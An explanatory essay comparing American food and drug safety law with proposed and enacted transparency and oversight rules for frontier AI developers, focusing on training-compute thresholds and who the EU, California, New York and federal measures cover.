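# Transparency and oversight of frontier AI developers on the model of food and drug safety

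## What food and drug safety law does and why it is proposed for AI

Food and drug safety law governs what companies may sell for people to eat, drink or take as medicine, and what they must do before and after the sale. In the United States, the main regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which covers medicines, medical devices, cosmetics and most food; the Department of Agriculture regulates meat and poultry. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) reports that FDA-regulated products account for about 20 cents of every dollar American consumers spend. Over the past decade, lawyers and researchers, and more recently some government officials, have proposed similar rules for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

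Food and drug safety law covers two regimes that start from nearly opposite presumptions. A company can sell a new biscuit without the FDA testing or approving the recipe first. There are exceptions, such as new food additives, which need approval unless experts generally recognise them as safe. The company does have to register its factory, keep it clean, label the product, keep records of its suppliers and customers, and recall the biscuit if it turns out to be dangerous. The FDA mostly enforces these rules once the product is on sale, through inspections, sampling and, if necessary, court action.

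A company cannot legally sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company must file its plans with the agency before testing the drug on people, then run trials in stages and submit the results. The FDA decides whether the results show that the drug is safe and effective for a particular use. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects for as long as the drug is on sale. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and only the riskiest, Class III, normally go through full approval.

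Food law lets a company sell a biscuit that nobody has studied, but drug law doesn't let it sell an unstudied drug. People who call for "an FDA for AI" nearly always mean something like drug law. The AI laws passed so far are much more like food law. They require developers to document, plan and report, but not to get a regulator's approval before launch. Much confusion in the debate comes from treating the two as the same.

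### Four American laws and what prompted them

At the end of the nineteenth century, American sellers of "patent medicines" could make almost any claim about their products. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky describes how Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, began studying preservatives such as formaldehyde in 1902 by feeding them to volunteers from the department's staff, known as the "poison squad". Wiley took the results to women's clubs and journalists, and Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago meat-packing plants, added to the disgust. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled products from interstate trade. In 1916, government chemists tested Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment and found that it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

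Under the 1906 law, a dangerous medicine was legal if its label was truthful. In 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is a poison, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed over 100 people, many of them children. No law had required the company to test it. The FDA's legal ground for seizing the stock was that the word "elixir" falsely implied the product contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show the FDA evidence of safety before marketing a new drug. This requirement was still fairly weak, because a company could go ahead if the agency raised no objection within a fixed period.

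The famous test of this premarket review came in 1960, when the American application for thalidomide reached Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer in her first month in the job. The drug, a sleeping pill that its German maker also promoted for morning sickness, was already on sale in dozens of countries. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and refused to approve the application, despite dozens of visits from the American licensee. By 1961 doctors in Europe were reporting severe birth defects, and Javorsky gives an estimate of at least 10,000 affected children. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required manufacturers to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to obtain informed consent from the people they tested it on. Manufacturers also could no longer sell a new drug simply because the FDA had not objected to their application.

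Unlike new drugs, ordinary food does not need federal approval before it is sold. In 2006 bagged spinach carrying a dangerous strain of *E. coli* made about 200 people ill. In 2008 and 2009 salmonella in products from a single firm, the Peanut Corporation of America, made more than 700 people ill and contributed, by the official count, to nine deaths. The firm had shipped peanut products after tests found salmonella in them, and no federal law required it to send those results to the FDA. The Food Safety Modernization Act, which President Obama signed in January 2011, did not introduce an approval requirement for ordinary food. It required most food factories to write and follow a plan for controlling hazards, tightened record-keeping and inspection, and gave the FDA power to order food recalls, which the agency could previously only request except in the case of infant formula.

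The peanut case is probably the closest of these episodes to the position of AI developers, who run most of the tests on their own models and decide what to do with the results. Advocates usually cite thalidomide instead, which is a better story but supports a slightly different conclusion from the one they draw. Kelsey, a stubborn reviewer, stopped the drug through a safety review under the 1938 law, before any statute required controlled trials of whether a drug works. Thalidomide is therefore good evidence for giving someone outside the company the power to block a product, but weaker evidence about how much proof that person should require.

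Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, and her essay is advocacy. She claims that regulation turned a race to the bottom into a race to the top. Before the FDA, a company that paid for careful trials put itself at a disadvantage; afterwards, its competitors had to pay for them too. She also acknowledges drawbacks. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She attributes part of this decline to regulators being blamed for bad approvals and getting little credit for good ones, and adds that the expense of compliance pushes small companies to turn to large ones. The figure can't separate the effect of regulation from the simpler possibility that chemists found the easy drugs first. Even so, some of these drawbacks could carry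 over if AI is regulated on the drug model.

### The AI terms

A frontier AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. To train it, a company runs large amounts of text, images and other data through the program and adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. Because developers don't code the resulting abilities by hand, they have to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

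*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that this process takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips running continuously would take about twelve days.

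A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, and each law sets its own test for who counts. In *An FDA for AI?*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote the Ada Lovelace study. Stein said they avoided "frontier" because the frontier keeps moving and is therefore hard to define. They preferred "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model on which other companies build their own products. Stein's objection is fair, since a law that regulates the frontier has to say where it lies. But "foundation model" also covers many small, unremarkable systems, and most of the recent legislation targets only the few most capable ones.

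A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. An example is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, with the share of correct answers as the score. *Evaluation* is the broader term for any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including benchmarks and week-long attempts by experts to talk a model into helping with a cyberattack. A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It resembles the leaflet in a box of medicine, but the FDA approves the wording of a drug's label, while the developer alone writes the system card.

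### How the proposal developed

The phrase "an FDA for algorithms" goes back at least to a 2017 article of that title by Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer. Tutt wanted a federal agency that would classify algorithms by their complexity and capacity for harm, keep the riskiest off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective, and impose disclosure rules and limits on use. In a passage reprinted in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), he argued that complex drugs are like "black-box algorithms" because people can observe what goes in and what comes out without understanding much of what happens in between. The FDA has a century of experience judging such products by their effects.

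The idea reached Congress on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when a senator asked witnesses at a hearing what rules they would write. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, asked for an FDA-style safety review before any wide deployment, an agency that could recall systems afterwards, and funding for safety research. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a similar answer. As AI Now quotes him, he would "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", set tests that a model must pass before deployment, and require independent audits. Altman's threshold was based on capability, but legislators have since mostly used training compute as a stand-in because companies can measure it. Also in 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in a paper on frontier AI regulation, discussed requiring a government licence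 to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. They pointed to drug manufacturing, aviation and banking as industries where licences are normal.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, developed the comparison in much more detail that December, drawing on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It based its proposals on the regulation of Class III medical devices, arguing that foundation models are at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and possibly as dangerous. Its 16 recommendations cover a model's whole life. Developers would tell the regulator about large training runs in advance and document their models and datasets. A new model would need approval, with third-party audits, before it went on the market. Developers would then report incidents, including near misses, and regulators could compel them to restrict, suspend or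 retire a model that proved harmful.

Stein and Dunlop also wanted AI regulation to adopt the FDA's burden of proof, which lies with the company. Dunlop said that in AI the burden often lay with the regulator. In the conversation with Hendrix, he gave the example of the British government's AI Safety Institute, which at the time had been promised early access to new models but then had to find the dangers itself. Under the FDA's approach, the developer would have to show that its model is safe, and failing to do so would be reason enough to keep the model off the market. Dunlop thought requiring approval would also educate the regulator, because the agency could demand information before any harm had spread. He attributed the FDA's expertise to decades of doing this.

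The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged that compliance costs could entrench large companies. It also noted that trials may miss abilities nobody thought to look for, because a general-purpose model lacks the narrow purpose for which a device can be tested, and that most experts in a new field work for the companies under review. Stein gave Hendrix a cost estimate of under 2 per cent for the EU's planned rules on the riskiest general-purpose models, but did not say 2 per cent of what. He also said those rules were lighter than the regime he was proposing, so the estimate does little to answer the objection about compliance costs.

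AI Now, an American institute that studies the social effects of AI and is generally critical of the large technology companies, examined the same idea in 2024 and was more sceptical. It called the "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. Its main objection was to reviewing general models in the same way as specific products. A regulator can assess whether an AI product for reading X-rays works and whom it harms because the product has a defined use, but the general model underneath has none, and identifying all its possible harms in advance may not be feasible. AI Now thought financial regulation, which addresses failures that spread through a whole system, might be a better guide for general models. It still wanted mandatory documentation of these models and their training data so that others could evaluate what they build on them.

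People who take the comparison seriously disagree most sharply about whether to focus checks on the base model or on the products built with it. This matters because frontier proposals target the base model. The Ada Lovelace Institute would put its main checkpoint there, arguing that risks begin to multiply at that stage. The AI Now Institute would do most of the checking on the products. Both have a point. A bank's regulator can reasonably check a lending tool but is not well placed to find out whether the model inside it can write malware, and any such ability would be present wherever the model is used.

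AI Now also made two arguments for the FDA model that have little to do with blocking dangerous products. The first, which it takes from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, is that people knew little about how medicines worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, the approval process produces knowledge, and the studies would be worth having even if the FDA never refused anything. The second is that drug companies have had to prove since 1962 that their products work, while AI policy has focused on harm and left claims of usefulness untested. This is a real gap, but it is hard to see how anyone would fill it for a model that is supposed to be useful for everything.

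AI Now's survey of the debate includes opponents such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who argued that licensing and an FDA for algorithms would lead to technological stagnation and threaten the American lead in computing. Opponents were winning the debate when AI Now published the survey in the summer of 2024, and AI Now wrote that mandatory review before release of any kind looked like a distant prospect.

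### From the White House to Hinton

By the spring of 2026, regulating AI like drugs was a much closer prospect. In April Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in a television interview with Fox Business that AI models should be released only after they have "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". *Who Must Do What Under a Mandatory Federal AI Review*, an article on the website of the technology firm Tech Jacks Solutions, is the source of this quotation and describes it as the first time a senior official had named the drug model as the administration's intention. There was no draft law to accompany the remark.

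On 2 June President Trump signed a much milder measure, Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order also states that nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, had lobbied against that draft, and CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes him calling the shorter period "a game changer", because developers could comply without delaying a launch. He also understood the order to cover only models that mark a real jump in cyber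 ability, not routine updates.

The licensing clause rules out the drug model. The order also falls short of the food model, because a food factory must keep records and admit inspectors, while the order relies on voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that on the same day OpenAI called for a binding national framework with independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory testing before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests models by agreement with the leading developers. The Decoder suspects mixed motives, because a compulsory federal review would suit large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The suspicion is reasonable, since drug law also puts small firms at a disadvantage, but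 OpenAI's motives don't affect whether the tests would work.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for helping to develop modern AI, took up the comparison in October 2026. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that he said on a podcast that a drug company must do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA before it sells anything, and that AI should have at least that. Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it* reports that in a later Guardian interview he asked that companies give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. This is the 1962 drug standard, which requires evidence of benefit as well as safety, and he cited thalidomide as the reason not to release first and sue later. He did not say what the statistics would measure. A drug trial counts recoveries and side effects among patients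 with one disease, and nobody has yet described the equivalent for a system that hundreds of millions of people use for unrelated purposes.

### The instruments and the laws

Compute thresholds, standardised tests, redacted provenance reports and penalties form a package drawn from several of these proposals. The Ada Lovelace study comes closest to combining them. It covers evaluation, documentation and notice of large training runs, and a footnote allows that dataset records could stay confidential as commercially sensitive. It mentions fines when describing the FDA, but its own recommendations rely on powers of investigation and clearer liability. The table pairs each food or drug instrument with its closest AI counterpart.

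| Food or drug instrument | What the company must do | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes for devices | Meet heavier duties for riskier products | Compute threshold |
| Laboratory tests and clinical trials | Produce evidence about the product | Evaluations, including benchmarks |
| Ingredient labels and supplier records | Disclose what went into the product and who supplied it | Provenance report: a record of a model's data, the models it derives from and their suppliers |
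| Trade-secret protection | Show the regulator what the public may not see | Redaction: removing protected information before sharing a document |
| Hazard plan | Name each hazard, the step that controls it and the limit to meet | Safety framework: a written plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks |
| Factory inspection | Open premises and records to outsiders | Independent audit |
| Drug label | State uses, risks and test results | System card |
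| New drug approval | Wait for the regulator's decision | Approval before release |
| Adverse event report | Report harm in use, whether or not the product caused it | Incident report |
| Recall | Take the product back | Restricting, suspending or retiring a model |
| Fines, seizure and prosecution | Pay, lose the stock or face trial | Financial penalties |

The EU AI Act, the two California statutes and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on developers, but none requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

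| Law or bill | What it is and where it stands |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU regulation, in force since August 2024; its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | State law on frontier developers' safety frameworks and incident reports, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | State law on disclosure of training data, in force since 1 January 2026 |
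| New York RAISE Act | State law on frontier developers, with effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State measure on frontier AI that began in the Illinois Senate |
| Executive Order 14409 | Presidential order of 2 June 2026; testing before release is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress; not law |

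## Training-compute thresholds and the developers they cover

Drug law starts from a product and its intended use. In the United States, an article counts as a drug if its seller intends it to treat or prevent disease, or to change how the body works. Peppermint oil can therefore be sold as a flavouring or as a drug, depending on what the seller claims for it. Before human trials, a company files an investigational new drug application describing one substance and the planned study, then waits 30 days in case the FDA puts the study on hold. Any approval covers that product at stated doses for stated uses. To market the drug for another disease, the company must submit new evidence.

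Medical device law instead sorts products by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, mostly have to register, label the product honestly and follow basic manufacturing rules. Class II, which includes powered wheelchairs, adds requirements specific to each type of device, and makers usually have to show that their version is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Pacemakers are in Class III. A new kind of device with no older one to compare it to goes into Class III automatically and stays there until the FDA agrees that it is less risky. The FDA can also reclassify a type of device. In 2016, after years of injury reports, it moved surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina from Class II to Class III.

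A general-purpose AI model has no intended use, so legislators need another way to define what they are regulating. They could attach duties to the model, to a deployed system (the model plus the software, tools and safeguards around it) or to the company. Frontier laws mostly identify the model by its training compute, then set heavier or lighter duties according to the company's size. The California and New York laws have nothing like the automatic Class III, so a model trained with less compute than the threshold stays outside them even when nobody has examined what it can do.

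### Estimating training compute

A company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. N excludes inactive parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token.

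The estimate is accurate enough for legal purposes unless a model is close to the threshold. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for the largest model. The formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, and Meta's own figure was 3.8 × 10^25.

Suppose a company plans a model with 500 billion active parameters (5 × 10^11) and 30 trillion training tokens (3 × 10^13). The formula gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the 10^26 threshold in most American texts. The company then trains the model further with a long course of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and puts the model above the threshold.

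Reinforcement learning makes up 18 per cent of the total in this example, which was a realistic share by mid-2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that when compute thresholds first appeared, people assumed initial training used about 99 per cent of the compute. By the time they wrote, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected that share to grow, in which case a law that counted only initial training would miss more of the total every year.

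All of the main texts count compute used after the initial training run. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, adds "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" to the original run. Another House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, and California's SB 53 have almost the same wording, and New York has adopted California's definition. The EU AI Act includes later compute through a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, which also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. The example model therefore crosses the threshold under all of these texts. In the EU, where the threshold is 10^25, it would have crossed about a ninth of the way through its initial training.

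SB 53's definition, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, makes a person a frontier developer only if that person "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. This sensibly excludes a start-up that fine-tunes another company's giant model. But suppose one company trains the example model to 9 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it, and a second company adds the reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took more than 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither company used that much, so on this wording California seems to have no frontier developer to regulate.

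### Coverage rules in the main laws and bills

The American rules all set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations but differ on company size. According to the National Law Review's summary of California's SB 53, anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above that threshold is a frontier developer, and "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have additional duties. The table compares SB 53 with the other rules.

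| Law or bill | Compute line | Company, user or other test | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes "systemic risk" | No revenue test; the European Commission can add models below the line, partly on the number of users | The Commission, up or down |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The Legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
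| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The Legislature; the act also has a section on rulemaking |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, "large" means revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; "very large" means above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | An under secretary of commerce, upwards only |
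| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Above 10^26 is one of four alternative tests | The others are risky capabilities, 10 million monthly users and 10 million monthly downloads | The Federal Trade Commission, up or down |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act lists Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws as closely related state statutes on frontier safety. The summary is also a better source for the Act's compute threshold than the July text, which prints it as "10✖26", literally 260.

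New York's original RAISE Act used a different test, applying to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). An analysis on JD Supra explains that the act also covered certain smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced the compute-spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. This gave companies a single definition across both states, but New York lost its explicit rule on smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs, a rule California never had.

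The federal drafts moved from revenue towards spending as the basis for coverage. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) discusses a June 2026 draft with one of its two sponsors. That draft defined a large frontier developer by $500 million in annual revenue. Seven weeks later, the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which combined revenue and spending tests. Its revenue floor is low, at $50 million over three years, or less than $17 million a year, so the spending requirement mostly determines which developers are covered. Congressman Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to research investment leaves smaller innovators free to build.

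Even a low revenue floor can exclude a well-funded developer that sells nothing. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, spend it on training a model above 10^26 FLOP, and have no sales. It would be a frontier developer under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but not a large frontier developer, because both laws require revenue for that status. It could be just as dangerous as a laboratory with customers, and fewer outsiders would be using its models and noticing problems.

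The measures differ more in who can update their definitions than in the thresholds themselves. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that, under a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

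The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to review the thresholds every two years, with the aim of covering the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The review must take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, yet the under secretary may only raise the thresholds. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, the under secretary could publish that finding but could not lower the thresholds in response. Under a similar limit, the FDA could not have tightened its rules on surgical mesh. A revised version of the bill is in preparation, though its full text was still unpublished in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

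### What a compute threshold misses

The 10^26 threshold became prominent in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Supporters wanted a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above the threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They accept that the law routinely uses proxies, but object that this one was already becoming a worse measure of what it was meant to represent.

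One reason is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, developers could match a 10^26 FLOP model two years later with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is uncertain. Halving times from five to fourteen months fitted the data, and these would put the figure between about 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which is quite different from whether they can help someone attack a power station.

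Efficiency gains don't take the leading developers below the threshold, because these developers tend to use the saved compute to improve their best models. The companies that fall below it are followers that reproduce last year's abilities with less compute. Those abilities can still be dangerous, and Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because it thought the model's hacking skill was. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, another developer could match that skill two years later without crossing 10^26 FLOP, provided Mythos Preview took less than 8 × 10^26. In the findings of ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

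Distillation, or training a small model on a large one's outputs, is a faster way to follow leading developers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek further trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its own much larger R1 model. DeepSeek reported that the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini on most of the mathematics, science and coding tests it listed. Alibaba had trained the Qwen series on up to 18 trillion tokens, so by the formula, the small model's initial training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The 800,000 examples add very little, leaving the total below even the EU's threshold. The EU recital on synthetic data would count the compute used to generate the examples, but no one's total includes the far larger amount used to train R1.

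Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more compute to answer a question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known model to improve markedly when it had longer to work through a question. Each token a model writes takes about 2 × N operations, so the model with 500 billion active parameters uses about 10^15 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and a hundred times as much for 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra reasoning may let it solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, but its training compute stays the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related worry about systems that run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel. Each small model might fall under the threshold, and there is no good reason to assume that the combined system is safer than one big model.

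They also use o1-mini, the smaller version released alongside o1, as evidence that thresholds were already failing. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly would have fallen outside SB 1047. The example is slightly weaker against the current laws, because a company that trains one model above the threshold becomes a frontier developer and has to set up the required staff and procedures. But the safety framework that the FRONTIER Act requires needs to cover only the company's frontier models, so a capable small model could fall outside the framework even when the Act covers its developer.

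Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions about what to count that any precise definition has to settle. One is whether to count work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier saved version. If the run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP had to repeat an eighth of its work, the chips would have performed about 1.01 × 10^26 operations to produce the same model. Another is whether to count the computation used to try a new technique that turns out to do nothing. A model may also keep learning after release, in which case training never ends and the total rises for as long as anyone uses it. Their hardest case is a model that helps to discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. The laws have since settled whether to include reinforcement learning, but most of the other questions remain open in the American texts. States could settle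 them differently, and a company near the threshold would have reason to choose the interpretation that suited it best.

Thresholds can also cover too many developers. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually reaches ordinary companies with ordinary products, and a regulator with few technical staff has to divide them among more companies. SB 1047 added a $100 million cost requirement for this reason. No single number can account for both cheaper compute, which is a reason to raise the threshold, and better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

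### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law identify companies by their spending on AI. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They deliberately leave open what the covered companies should have to do. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The $1 billion threshold is also illustrative, but on an annual basis it is about three times as high as the FRONTIER Act's, which is $1 billion over three years.

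Ball and Ramakrishnan reject the comparison with drugs. They think AI developers are more like banks, because a deployed model needs continuous monitoring against people who try to trick it or break its safeguards. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, and a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. At a bank, a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Some of the gravest AI risks also are not tied to a particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful algorithm, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent both.

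The comparison leaves out food law, although food law fits the proposal better than drug law does. A food company's duties apply largely to the factory rather than to each recipe, and the hazard-plan rules of 2011 reduce the requirements for businesses averaging less than $1 million a year in sales, adjusted for inflation and measured over three years. The revenue tiers in SB 53 and the RAISE Act work in much the same way. But the food rule is lighter for small producers partly because they feed fewer people. That reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a small company can release a model that people around the world download within a day.

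A spending test is also hard to define. Someone has to decide whether a new data centre, a chip design team or a failed experiment counts as AI research. Under the sample wording, coverage depends on whether the company has the "express or foreseeable aim" of building something comparable to human cognition, which lawyers could dispute for years. The test would also cover a big company that spends heavily and produces mediocre models, but miss a frugal one that produces a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that the identity of the leading companies changes far more slowly than their technology (they count five to ten such firms in the United States). That is a strong practical point as long as frontier work stays expensive.

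### Capability triggers and combined tests

The most direct approach would be to regulate models that can do dangerous things. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act tries this in the first of its four tests, which covers a model that performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks posing a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights and several other interests. The executive order of June 2026 also does this, using a classified benchmark to determine which models qualify for its voluntary testing scheme. In principle, a capability trigger is the closest thing to a device class, because it is based on what the product might do to people.

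If a law covers models based on their dangerous capabilities, somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this gives developers a reason not to test, since a company that never checks whether its model can help design a virus has no awkward result to disclose. Dangerous capabilities may also emerge partway through training, when they are hardest to measure, and researchers disagree about which properties should cause alarm. Having a government body test every large model could address much of this. The law would then need another rule for deciding which models to test, and compute is an obvious candidate.

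User counts, by contrast, measure exposure well, but only after it has happened. Ten million monthly users is a reasonable trigger for the transparency bill's requirement to tell the public about training data and known limitations. It would be a poor trigger for duties meant to prevent a catastrophe, since a single competent malicious user might be enough to cause one. The bill also exempts fully open-source models, however many people download them, even though nobody can undo their release.

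In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested around the time of the SB 1047 veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They want legislators to say what a rule is for before choosing how to measure who falls under it. For example, a duty to report accidents might depend on the number of users, and a duty to test for weapons knowledge on compute. They also recommend that governments be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. Neither the FRONTIER Act's power to raise the numbers nor the transparency bill's power to update them extends to replacing the metric.

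Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would combine a compute threshold with a financial test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a laboratory with $3 billion and no customers if it spent more than $1 billion of that on AI research in a year. Because the proposal would regulate large developers, including Anthropic, it is hard to accuse the company of trying to burden small rivals. But adding a financial test can only narrow the set of developers that the compute threshold covers, so a cheap distilled model below that threshold would still be excluded however much its developer earned.

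### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds concedes most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and shouldn't decide by itself which safeguards a model needs. They would use it to pick out, early and with little effort, the few models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments can then establish which of those are dangerous. On this view, a threshold can catch some harmless models and still work as intended, because the later checks can clear them.

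SB 53 lists criteria that the Department of Technology must consider when it recommends new definitions, and they seem to suit a compute threshold. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, companies should be able to tell before training or deployment whether the law covers them, the method should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. A company can calculate its training compute from the planned number of parameters and tokens months before a run begins. Outsiders can estimate it roughly from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and users can't be counted until it is released. Annual revenue is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether a company is training a frontier model.

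Large differences in compute are also hard to hide. A developer within 5 per cent of the threshold can argue about restarts and synthetic data, but it can't make a 10^27 run look like a 10^25 one without hiding a building full of chips. The American texts count "integer or floating-point" operations, because a developer could otherwise avoid the threshold by having its chips do the arithmetic in whole numbers. The EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations.

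A compute threshold misses dangerous models that are small, however carefully the compute is counted. Among current laws, the EU's handles this problem best, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't. The threshold determines whether the Commission or the company has to make the argument, which is roughly how medical device law treats a new kind of device. American legislators have preferred a fixed threshold, which is easier to comply with but harder to correct.

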